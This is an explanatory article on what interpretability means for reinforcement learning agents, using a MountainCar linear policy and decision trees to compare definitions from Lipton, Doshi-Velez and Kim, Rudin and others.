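# What interpretability means for reinforcement learning agents, and why it is hard to define

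## Learned agents and what people want to understand about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever has brought in more reward, without anyone supplying the correct action. This produces a rule for acting that no person wrote and that often no person can read. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand such an agent.

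### The basic loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. This is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action in a given state. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters. The state of a moving car, for example, must include its velocity as well as its position.

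MountainCar is a standard practice task from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it must first back up the left-hand hill to build speed. Gymnasium, a software library of such tasks, documents the details on its *Mountain Car* page. The state is two numbers, the position x (from −1.2 to 0.6) and the velocity v (from −0.07 to 0.07). At each step the car can accelerate left, do nothing or accelerate right. Accelerating changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, gravity changes it by −0.0025 cos(3x), and the new velocity is then added to the position. Every step gives a reward of −1. An episode (one run of the task) starts with the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4 and ends when the car reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps.

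The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, usually discounted so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. In MountainCar without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps the car took.

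The value function V(s) is an agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. This equals the expected value of r + γV(s′), where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. If Q in some MountainCar state is −90 for pushing left and −110 for pushing right, the car should reach the goal twenty steps sooner by pushing left. Many learning algorithms estimate Q and then have the agent take the action with the highest estimate.

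The simplest way to store a policy or Q-function is in a table with one row per state. Dividing MountainCar's position and velocity into a hundred intervals each gives a manageable 10,000 rows, but a game screen can show more different pictures than any table could list, and a table has no useful entry for a state the agent never visited. Deep reinforcement learning therefore stores either one in a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple operation such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Similar states tend to get similar outputs, so the network also covers states that never came up in training.

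The drawback of using a neural network is that people can't easily understand it by reading it. A small network for MountainCar, with two inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs, has 4,547 adjustable numbers, and none of them has an obvious meaning. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) lists this opacity among the weaknesses that deep reinforcement learning inherits from deep learning, along with needing a lot of data and tending to overfit the training environment.

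### Other ways to write a policy down

A policy does not have to be a large network. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses several smaller forms. A linear policy computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons, such as whether the velocity is below 0.01, and each path ends in a leaf that holds an action. An oblique decision tree uses a weighted sum of several inputs in each comparison instead of a single input. The paper also includes small neural networks, which have only a few units in each layer.

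A policy can also be a program, with conditions and branches like ordinary code. The system in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) translates the raw state of a scheduling problem into concepts that people recognise, then uses linear models over those concepts inside a program. According to a theorem in the paper, deeper programs make stronger policies, but they are also longer, and people struggle with large programs, so the system caps the depth at four. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists further forms, including rule sets, graphs, equations and hierarchies in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones. Of the 54 works in the survey that learn a readable policy directly, 20 use hierarchies, 10 use decision trees and only 3 use programs.

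### A complete policy in three lines

Kohler and colleagues print one linear policy for MountainCar in full. It has nine numbers. The car takes whichever action has the highest score:

| Action | Score | Score at x = −0.5, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 | 0.0905 |
| Do nothing | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63 | −0.5275 |
| Accelerate right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 | 0.4355 |

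The last column shows the calculation for a car at rest near the bottom of the valley. The velocity terms are zero, so the score for accelerating right is −0.763 × (−0.5) + 0.054 = 0.4355. This is higher than the other two scores, so the car accelerates right.

A reader can now do this by hand for any state, which most people can't do with a network. Some algebra also shows that accelerating right outscores accelerating left whenever v is greater than about 0.044x + 0.013. At x = −0.5, accelerating right outscores accelerating left unless the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009. So the policy is roughly to push the way the car is moving, which is how one rocks a car out of a ditch. Doing nothing wins only when the car is moving fairly fast to the right.

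But the rule doesn't show why it uses −30.830 rather than −20. Kohler and colleagues obtained their linear policies by fitting a regression to a trained network's choices, so any reason for the number lies in the network and its training. The scores are also easy to mistake for Q-values. They cannot be forecasts of return, because every return in MountainCar is negative and the score of 0.4355 is positive.

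The three lines and their nine numbers also don't show the car moving back and forth over an episode, which it must do to reach the flag. To see that, one has to work through the rule together with the physics. Starting from rest at −0.5, the car pushes right and climbs to about −0.27, where it runs out of speed. The rule then switches to pushing left. The car rolls back through the valley and up the opposite slope to about −1.0, turns, and has enough speed to pass the flag.

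The same exercise also reveals a failure when the car starts at −0.41. The rule again pushes right, but the car is close to the point (about −0.386) where engine and gravity balance. It rocks gently around that point, never far enough or fast enough for the rule to switch to pushing left, and it is still there when the 200 steps run out. Every start between −0.42 and −0.40, a tenth of the starting range, ends this way. Kohler and colleagues printed the rule to illustrate a format, so its failure is not evidence against their stronger policies. Still, a person could check every multiplication in the rule without suspecting that the car gets stuck.

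By contrast, Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied a network for the same task, MountainCar, into a decision tree with as many as 340 leaves. The tree earned almost the same return as the network (−102 on average, against −101). Each decision takes only a series of easy comparisons, with no multiplication. But in a tree with 340 leaves, the longest path must have at least nine comparisons, and few people could keep the whole tree in mind. Whether it is easier to understand than the nine numbers depends on what the person wants to know.

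### Why this action, how it works, what it is for

A clinician who receives a treatment recommendation from a learned policy mostly wants to know why the policy recommends this treatment for this patient. A good average return does not help much with that, because an agent that usually performs well can still make one terrible choice. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining single actions, gives the example of a taxi agent that suddenly turns into a wall. The method searches for the neighbouring states in which the agent would have acted the same way and for the smallest change to the state that would have altered the action. Both can be worked out by hand for the MountainCar rule, which pushes right when the car is at rest at −0.5. It would do the same from any other resting position up to about −0.30, and a leftward velocity of 0.009 would be enough to change the action.

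A regulator deciding whether to allow a driverless car needs to understand how its policy works as a whole. A good explanation of one turn at one junction is not much use, because the regulator has to worry about junctions that nobody has tested. Developers also need to understand the whole policy before they release an agent, when they check its decisions against their own expectations and the law. When something has gone wrong, they ask about single actions to find the fault.

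People also want to know what goal an agent is pursuing. Even the designer who wrote the reward function may not know, because a trained policy can fail to maximize its reward or can collect it in a way the designer didn't anticipate. People who work alongside an agent also need some idea of its goals to coordinate with it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, treat "Why did you take action A?" and "What is the agent working to achieve?" as separate questions and propose a test for each. To test whether people understand an agent's actions, researchers give them an explanation and ask them to predict what the agent will do next. To test whether people understand its goal, researchers train several agents on different reward functions and ask people to pick the right goal from a list. In the paper's example,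 a soldier in a small grid world might be protecting a villager, only killing skeletons, or trying to die as soon as possible.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In MountainCar, someone who has only the nine numbers can predict every action without knowing there is a flag. But knowing only the goal, which is to reach the flag quickly, is not enough to tell whether a car at rest at −0.5 will push left or right.

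Other researchers categorise what needs explaining differently. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action, with no separate category for goals. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) instead distinguishes between explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In its example, an agent follows the directions on signposts and ignores the distances, but the distances still help an observer predict the agent's return. Glanois and colleagues add that a good explanation for an end user may be a poor one for an engineer or a legislator, and they mostly take the engineer's perspective.

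### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are broadly two ways to answer such questions. One is to build the agent around a policy that people can read, such as a small decision tree. The other is to keep the network as the policy and use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model generated after training. An example is a heatmap of the parts of a game screen that most affected the network's choice.

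Most authors recognise this distinction, but they name it differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016), writing mainly about systems that classify and predict, counts both transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?") as interpretability. Lipton warns that the division between them is not absolute. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a passive quality of the model itself and use "explainability" for actively explaining the model from outside, while noting that many papers treat the two words as synonyms. For Gyevnar and Towers, explainability is an agent's ability to put its actions into terms that people understand. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) calls a model explainable only if one can connect it to underlying principles.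 Under that definition, Newtonian gravity is both interpretable and explainable. The MountainCar rule would presumably be interpretable but not explainable, because nothing ties its weights to the engine or the slope.

Rudin and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They exclude explanations of black boxes from interpretable machine learning and consider them often misleading. They point out that if a black box and its explanation disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong.

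The strict distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations is harder to maintain for copied policies. If the nine-number rule drives the car, it is an interpretable model, because whatever it does is what the agent does. The same rule is a post-hoc explanation, and may be false, when the original network drives and the rule is only used to explain it. Saulières classifies both uses as "interpretable policy".

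## Why interpretability has no agreed definition

Authors disagree about whether a copied policy counts as "interpretable". People also want different things from an interpretable agent, and a policy that provides one may not provide the others.

### Lipton's argument

Lipton argued in 2016 that interpretability has no agreed definition, and several surveys of reinforcement learning have since built on that argument. Authors often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. They may all share a definition that nobody has written down, or the word may have no clear meaning. To find out which, Lipton reviewed the reasons authors give for wanting interpretability and sorted them into five aims.

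One aim of interpretability is trust, which is itself ambiguous. If trusting a model means expecting it to perform well, a good test score should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. But trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model, or being willing to hand over control to it. Someone deciding whether to hand over control needs to know which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. They can step back without losing anything if the model fails only where people would fail too, but they should keep watching it if it fails on cases that people find easy.

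Authors also hope that interpretable models will point to causes. A regression that links thalidomide to birth defects shows only an association, but it gives scientists a hypothesis to test.

Another aim is transfer, meaning that a model should keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The data supported this because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given asthma patients less of the treatment that had lowered their risk. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the problem before a hospital used it.

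Sometimes people want more information than the output. When a student asks an adviser where to submit a paper, for example, the name of a conference alone doesn't help the student combine the adviser's knowledge with their own.

The last aim is fairness. Courts use models to predict who will reoffend, and an accuracy score gives little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate by race. People may also want to contest a decision about them. Lipton thinks this requires reasoning that someone could show to be false, and a way to get the decision changed if it is.

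The next premise is that these aims differ and sometimes conflict. A team might build transparent models to win doctors' trust, but if those models predict worse than opaque ones, they leave patients worse off. Trust can also conflict with fairness. Lipton cites findings that crediting admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination, so a reassuring explanation can help hide unfair treatment.

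Understanding a model can also make people trust it less. Rudin and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. *ReShap* (2026), which presents a method for producing readable policies, tests understanding and trust separately. In one task, participants work out an Atari agent's next action from its policy. In another, they watch clips of agents playing and rate how much they trust each agent.

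Lipton concludes that "interpretability" names several concepts and shows that authors use the word for different properties. Some mean that a model is simple enough to follow from start to finish, others that each of its parts has a meaning, and others that a separate method can explain its outputs afterwards. The argument needs this evidence as well as the five aims, because people can want to know a single quantity, such as temperature, for purposes as different as cooking, medicine and brewing.

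Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, compares linear models with human decision-makers. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but not in the sense of explaining which workings of the world it depends on. Humans are nearly the opposite, because they can explain their actions by referring to how the world works, but nobody can follow the computation in their brains. This suggests that interpretability is not a single property.

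### What this implies for reward functions

Lipton also noticed that, across these aims, people ask for interpretability when the formal objective of training misses something they care about. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to pick productive people and to behave ethically and legally, but ethics and legality are hard to turn into a score. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Someone tracking a missile can quantify their uncertainty about where it is, but they can't do that for a consideration that the problem statement leaves out.

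In reinforcement learning, the formal objective is the return, which comes from the reward function. Lipton was writing about supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and mentions agents only briefly. Because an agent acts on its environment, it can learn what its actions cause, which meets some of the aims of interpretability. But it still relies on a single well-defined number, so switching to reinforcement learning is unlikely to help with aims such as fairness, which people struggle to define.

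A high return also can't show that the reward function is right, because the return is calculated from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Suppose a designer trains an agent on that task and bases the reward on each patient's next blood test. The agent might learn to prescribe a drug that works quickly but has side effects that make many patients stop taking it within a year. Its return would still be high, so the designer would have to look at something else to find the problem, such as the policy or what happened to the patients.

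The argument also implies that people need interpretability less when the reward covers everything they want. MountainCar comes close to this, since people only want the car to arrive quickly. Here, checking the return works better than reading the policy. Anyone who ran the nine-number rule from a few hundred random starts would see some episodes end at −200 and know that the car had got stuck. They would still need to understand the rule to repair it.

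Lipton suggests that designers could close some of these gaps by writing better objectives. For instance, the designer of the cholesterol agent could subtract points for every patient who stops treatment. But nobody knows how to write down the remaining aims, which is probably part of why interpretability is so hard to define. People turn to interpretability where they can't express what they want as a number, so they will also struggle to measure how much an explanation helped.

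### Who needs to understand, and for what

Even when people agree on the aim, they differ in what they can understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as made of "cognitive chunks", the units in which a person takes in information, which depend on that person's experience. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, while a layperson sees two unrelated items. Experts may even prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, which is a problem for defining interpretability as smallness. People also have different amounts of time to understand an explanation. Someone making a decision at a patient's bedside must understand it quickly, but a scientist may have days.

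People also want interpretability for different purposes, which can affect whether a system needs to be interpretable at all. A good safety record may be enough for someone approving a system but not for someone investigating an accident. Doshi-Velez and Kim say a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences or if long use has shown that it works. They include aircraft collision avoidance, presumably for the second reason. Rudin and colleagues, however, argue that even if driverless cars are very reliable, it would be a problem if one crashed because its vision system malfunctioned and nobody could find out why.

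Interpretability also depends on whether people understand a model's inputs. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which deals with rules for assigning treatments, notes that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition. It distinguishes model interpretability, which concerns the model's structure, from variable interpretability, which concerns whether people understand the quantities the model uses. For example, a decision tree for MountainCar could use two mixtures of position x and velocity v, such as x + 10v and x − 10v, instead of position and velocity themselves. The tree could keep the same shape and number of leaves, but a comparison like "is x + 10v below −0.4?" would mean very little to most readers.

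### Terms, scores and the parts of an agent

Interpretability is also harder to define because researchers use several words for much the same quality. Glanois and colleagues list six in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, including "intelligibility" and "comprehensibility". In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin insists on separating interpretable models from explanations of black boxes, but still names the field by joining four such words with slashes.

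Definitions also change as authors pass them on. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* credits the researcher Tim Miller with defining interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) credits him with nearly the same definition, but for explainability.

"Transparency" is also used inconsistently. Lipton uses it as the general term for simulatability, decomposability and "algorithmic transparency", which means understanding the learning algorithm. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute three properties to Lipton, but they call only the third "transparency" and describe it as a better understanding of a system's function.

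Even with a clearer vocabulary, interpretability would still be hard to measure. Researchers can score a classifier by comparing its predictions with the correct labels, but no dataset comes with labels for how well a person has understood a model. They can measure fidelity, the share of states in which a surrogate picks the same action as the agent it imitates, but a surrogate with perfect fidelity may be as hard to understand as the agent. Doshi-Velez and Kim think that much of the field relies on "you'll know it when you see it". They find this reasonable up to a point, since humans are the right judges. But it doesn't help researchers decide whether a model that uses few features is more interpretable than one that uses few prototypes (typical examples against which it compares new cases).

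Interpretability is also harder to define for an agent than for a classifier, because an agent has more parts to understand. Glanois and colleagues divide these parts into three groups: the inputs, the models of how the environment changes and what is preferable, and the part that makes decisions. One part can be readable when another isn't. For example, a short decision tree that tests the brightness of single pixels has a readable structure, but its inputs mean nothing on their own. Glanois and colleagues therefore see little use in asking whether a whole reinforcement learning system is simulatable, and prefer to ask about each part separately. Qing and colleagues found that researchers already explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task, because explaining everything at once is too difficult for now.

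### Splitting the concept

Lipton recommends that authors say which kind of interpretability they mean. If they claim that a model is transparent in some sense, they should show it directly. If they offer post-hoc explanations, they should name an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

Separating the meanings of interpretability makes some old disputes easier to settle. Many authors say that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Lipton agrees if the claim is about the learning algorithm, because it provably converges to a unique solution. The claim may fail if it means that a person can follow the model's calculation, because a linear model can have thousands of inputs. It may also fail if it means that each part of the model is easy to understand, because linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network's performance.

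But splitting interpretability into several concepts doesn't settle which of them matter. Two teams could each define their terms carefully and report success, yet have results that don't bear on each other. Lipton accepts this in the 2017 paper, and calls the choice between definitions a normative question that researchers can't settle without asking the people affected. In Lipton's view, few researchers had asked them, although many papers mention the needs of doctors and lenders. Asking might also reveal demands that no method can meet. For example, if a lender insisted that the decision-maker understand what a loan is, an ordinary predictive model would fail that requirement however well it was explained.

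### Defining it by how one tests it

Doshi-Velez and Kim first define interpretability loosely, as the ability to explain something or present it in terms that a human understands. They then try to make the definition precise by describing how to test interpretability at three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, researchers could give clinicians explanations of a treatment policy and measure whether the clinicians catch more of its errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much human-written explanations help.

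Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but they can be laypeople doing a simpler task. Researchers might ask them to choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Such studies cost less and suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure.

Functionally-grounded evaluation needs no human participants. Researchers choose a formal proxy, such as the depth of a tree, and show that their method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate once somebody has tested the proxy on people.

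The scheme is attractive because it lets authors match their evidence to their claims. Someone who claims to have found a better algorithm for building small trees needs only a proxy measure, while someone who claims to help doctors has to test the method with doctors. Results at one level can also inform work at the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, researchers could look for the factors that make an explanation useful and predict which method would suit a new task.

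Each cell requires an experiment, however, and few people run them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, reports that researchers in that area rarely carry out application-grounded evaluation because it takes a lot of time and applies to only one use. Without such studies, nobody knows whether the quicker proxies track what matters. The survey also describes functionally-grounded evaluation as checking how well an explanation reflects the model. This differs from measuring a proxy like tree depth, because a shallow tree can still misrepresent the model.

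Clinicians might perform better with an agent simply because they follow its good advice, without understanding any of it. To measure interpretability rather than the usefulness of the policy, researchers would need a comparison group that gets the same advice with no explanation.

### Defining it domain by domain

Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition exists and don't think the field needs one. They call a model interpretable if it obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. The typical training problem is then to find the model f that minimises

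(1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

subject to any hard constraints on interpretability. The first term is the average error over n data points, and the penalty grows as the model becomes harder to understand. C sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a lower penalty.

An equivalent for an agent would be to maximise the return minus C times the number of leaves in its decision tree. The 340-leaf tree for MountainCar earns about −102. Suppose a 20-leaf tree earned −110. The large tree would score better if C were below 0.025, and the small tree if C were above it. So the user should choose the small tree if they would accept more than one extra time step to remove 40 leaves. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the user still has to choose C.

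The best argument for defining interpretability separately for each domain is that researchers already treat performance this way. They use accuracy for one problem and precision or recall for another, without first agreeing on a single definition of performance. Likewise, a good measure of interpretability for tabular data may be a bad one for images. People often want a model of tabular data to use few variables, but they would hardly call an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Rudin and colleagues expect researchers to refine the definition with domain experts, sometimes several times. This fits the complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the field has strayed from the needs of real problems.

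However, the analogy with performance is weaker than it looks. Accuracy and recall both summarize how predictions compare with correct answers, but a penalty on leaves involves no correct answers. The definition also relies on the phrase "more easily understood by humans", which leaves most of the concept undefined. A team could choose the penalty on which its own method does best and call that the standard for the domain. Consulting experts guards against this only if they have real influence over the choice. Rudin and colleagues themselves warn that a model can satisfy the formula without being interpretable enough to use.

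### Dropping the word

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan proposes a more radical solution, which is to discuss what people want interpretability for instead of interpretability itself. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical property captures it. People also usually want interpretability as a means to something else, so if they start by demanding an interpretable algorithm, they treat one possible solution as the problem.

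Part of the confusion is about what an explanation should contain. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) describes Krishnan's comparison to a person who answers a question and then justifies the answer by describing how their neurons fired. That account could be true and complete but give no reason to accept the answer. A full trace of a neural network's computation may have the same shortcoming.

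Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, describes how Krishnan would handle the separate aims. For justified belief in an algorithm's output, Krishnan turns to reliabilism, a family of philosophical theories that count a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't give reasons. A good track record could then be enough to justify believing the output. To prevent discrimination, people can examine the training data and measure outcomes for different groups. When an algorithm and a human expert disagree, people can test which features the algorithm responds to without following its steps.

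This has obvious appeal for reinforcement learning, where researchers can often run an agent thousands of times in simulation. They can count how often a simulated car leaves the road without needing a theory of understanding.

Buijsman objects that a track record is an average, and people often have to judge a single decision. Software can flag an unusual case, but it can't determine whether the algorithm handled that case sensibly. Similarly, two doctors who reach different conclusions from the same symptoms will ask each other for reasons, and a list of the symptoms each considered would do little to resolve their disagreement. Buijsman adds that people may need explanations to contest decisions or to debug a model. These objections show that explanations could be useful, but Buijsman doesn't claim to have shown that they are necessary, and suspects that whether they help people spot mistakes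 is partly an empirical question.

Lipton's observation about objectives raises a further difficulty for Krishnan's approach, which works best when people can name the end they want and test for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that for complex tasks no one can list all the ways a system may fail. Reading the policy might reveal a fault that no one thought to test for. This is a reason to keep looking inside agents, but it doesn't define interpretability. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, and allows that interpretability may matter for scientific discovery and public acceptance.

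### How reinforcement learning researchers state the problem

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) called the lack of definitions and of a common paradigm the biggest challenge in interpretable reinforcement learning. They made this claim in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that announced InterpPol, a workshop on interpretable policies at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference. They wrote that researchers had tried to quantify interpretability in general machine learning, but that nobody had done similar work specifically for reinforcement learning or had tools for comparing readable policies of different kinds, such as a tree and a program.

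The organisers invited papers on what an interpretable policy is and how to measure one, if possible without user studies. They also asked whether every task with a readable description has a readable solution. That question is specific to reinforcement learning. The rules of a game may fit on one page, but a good strategy for playing it may not.

Their own wording shows how hard it is to do without a definition, because it lets a policy be both interpretable by nature and hard to understand. They use "interpretability" to mean intrinsic explainability and count decision trees and programs as interpretable by nature. But they complain that trees copied from networks often have too many nodes for people to understand easily.

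Surveys have not settled the matter. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, don't define interpretability and explainability separately. When they turn to evaluation, they put interpretability together with clarity as something to test by asking people, and leave numerical measurement mostly to fidelity. Saulières, whose 2026 survey covers more than 250 papers, calls a policy inherently understandable when it is "interpretable by its form", for example because it is a set of rules or an equation. Saulières also finds no consensus on how to classify the methods. The 340-leaf tree for MountainCar shows how much depends on the choice of definition:

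| Survey | What the authors mean | Would the 340-leaf tree qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Glanois and colleagues, 2021 | A passive quality of a model, which they assess separately for each part of the agent | In part: each comparison has a meaning, but few people could take in the whole tree |
| Qing and colleagues, 2022 | Explainability: people understand the agent's decisions and outcomes and can predict its behaviour | As a type of model, yes; by the full definition, only if people can predict what it does |
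| Mohan and colleagues, 2023 | A mechanistic understanding of the system, with at least one of the properties they take from Lipton | Probably, because each comparison has a meaning |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | No separate definition; user studies show whether an explanation is clear | Trees count as transparent, but someone would have to ask people whether this one is clear |
| Saulières, 2026 | The policy has a readable form | Yes |

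Mohan and colleagues offer no metric because they think any metric might be subjective and give different results in different environments. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) agree that policy interpretability has no clear definition and that claims about it depend on the definition an author chooses. They still measure it, using proxies for simulatability that a computer can calculate without human participants.

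## Following every step, and knowing what each part means

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability concerns the whole model, decomposability concerns its parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns how it learned. A policy can have any of these properties without the others.

### Three kinds of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. Lipton uses this definition to make precise a stricter idea, that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. But reading a whole model and calculating one output are different tasks, so Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and one based on the computation needed to produce a single output.

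A decision tree can be easy to follow for any one action but too large to read in full. The 340-leaf tree for MountainCar contains 339 comparisons, but each action requires only the comparisons along one path. Doubling the leaves of a balanced tree adds one comparison to each path, so a balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about 20 comparisons per action. A person could work through those 20 but could not read the whole tree. Other policies are easy to understand but take too many steps to follow. Suppose a MountainCar policy is to try every possible sequence of 20 actions in the physics formula and take the first action of whichever sequence gets the car furthest to the right. A person can understand that rule from one sentence, but choosing an action requires checking about 3.5 billion sequences.

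In their 2024 workshop announcement, Kohler and colleagues describe simulatability as the time a human needs to compute a model's output. This measure covers only the second subtype, and the million-leaf tree would do well on it.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, for example, a node might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Mohan and colleagues instead use "decomposability" to mean structure in the task itself, as when a course divides into separate areas of knowledge.

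Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the learning algorithm behaves, particularly whether it will converge. This matters most when a system retrains itself on new data without anyone checking the result. Linear regression has this property, and deep learning mostly lacks it. Understanding the algorithm doesn't make the trained model easier to read.

### Cases where they come apart

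An agent in a grid world with 10,000 squares and four possible moves can store its Q-function in a table. Each number in the table has a plain meaning, which is the return the agent expects from one move on one square. A person can work out the agent's next move by looking up the four numbers for its square and picking the largest. Q-learning, the usual algorithm for filling in such a table, provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every move on every square and makes its updates gradually smaller. But the table has 40,000 entries, and few people would learn much about the agent's strategy by reading them.

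A very small model can have the opposite problem. A tree with two comparisons is easy to read, but if one of them tests whether unit 17 of a neural network is above 0.3, the reader can follow the rule without knowing what unit 17 represents. *ReShap* produces a tree that uses unnamed features like this one.

Even when every input has a clear meaning, the weights may be misleading. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Suppose vaccination lowers everyone's risk by 4 percentage points, and that without it older people have a 16% risk and younger people a 6% risk. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size, but 80% of older people get vaccinated and only 20% of younger people do. Then 10% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 8%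 of unvaccinated people, so a model with vaccination as its only input would give it a weight of +2 points. If the model also included age, the weight would be −4 points.

Both versions are easy to calculate by hand, and the standard fitting method has a unique solution for each. Both weights are correct. The +2 comes from comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people in general, and the −4 comes from comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age. So a weight's meaning depends on what else is in the model, and a reader who looks only at the +2 could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

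The nine-number rule for MountainCar has a similar problem. Only the ranking of its three scores determines the action, so a reader can interpret the differences between the scores' weights but not the sign of any one weight. For example, the score for accelerating left includes −30.830v. Adding 100v to all three scores would change that weight to +69.170 without changing any action, so the minus sign doesn't show that moving right counts against accelerating left.

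### No type of model is interpretable in itself

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because with enough inputs, rules or levels, any of them could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Glanois and colleagues make a similar point about simulatability in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. A person may be able to simulate a network with a few hidden units but not a very deep tree. On this view, a policy can meet Saulières's criterion of having a readable form without anyone being able to follow it.

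Lipton's definition also leaves open what counts as "reasonable time". If a person takes ten seconds per multiplication, working out one action with the nine-number rule takes six multiplications, or about a minute. The small MountainCar network, with two layers of 64 units, takes 4,416 multiplications, or about twelve hours. The standard convolutional network for Atari games takes roughly nine million, or about three years without a break.

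Lipton accepts that "reasonable" is subjective but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. This rules out the Atari network for everybody but doesn't settle the case of the MountainCar network, which takes about 700 times as long as the rule. Someone investigating an accident might be willing to spend twelve hours on one decision, but a passenger deciding whether to take the wheel doesn't have that long.

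### Judging an agent part by part

Unlike the classifiers that Lipton had in mind, an agent may have to perceive its surroundings, represent what it knows, reason and plan. Glanois and colleagues therefore judge its inputs, models and decision-making separately. The inputs include the way the agent processes its observations. The models are a transition model, which predicts how the environment will change, and a preference model, which is usually the reward function but can be a logic program. The decision-making part is the policy or value function.

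They see little use in a single verdict on the whole agent. To be simulatable as a whole, an agent would need simple inputs, simple models and a simple way of making decisions, which is hard to achieve in practical problems. Nearly every useful agent would therefore fail, and the verdict wouldn't show whether the difficulty lay in the agent's vision system or in its policy. Judging the parts separately shows these differences. One approach in the survey has inputs that people can't interpret, a simulatable reward model and simulatable decision-making. Another has simple inputs and a simulatable reward model, while its transition model and decision-making are decomposable.

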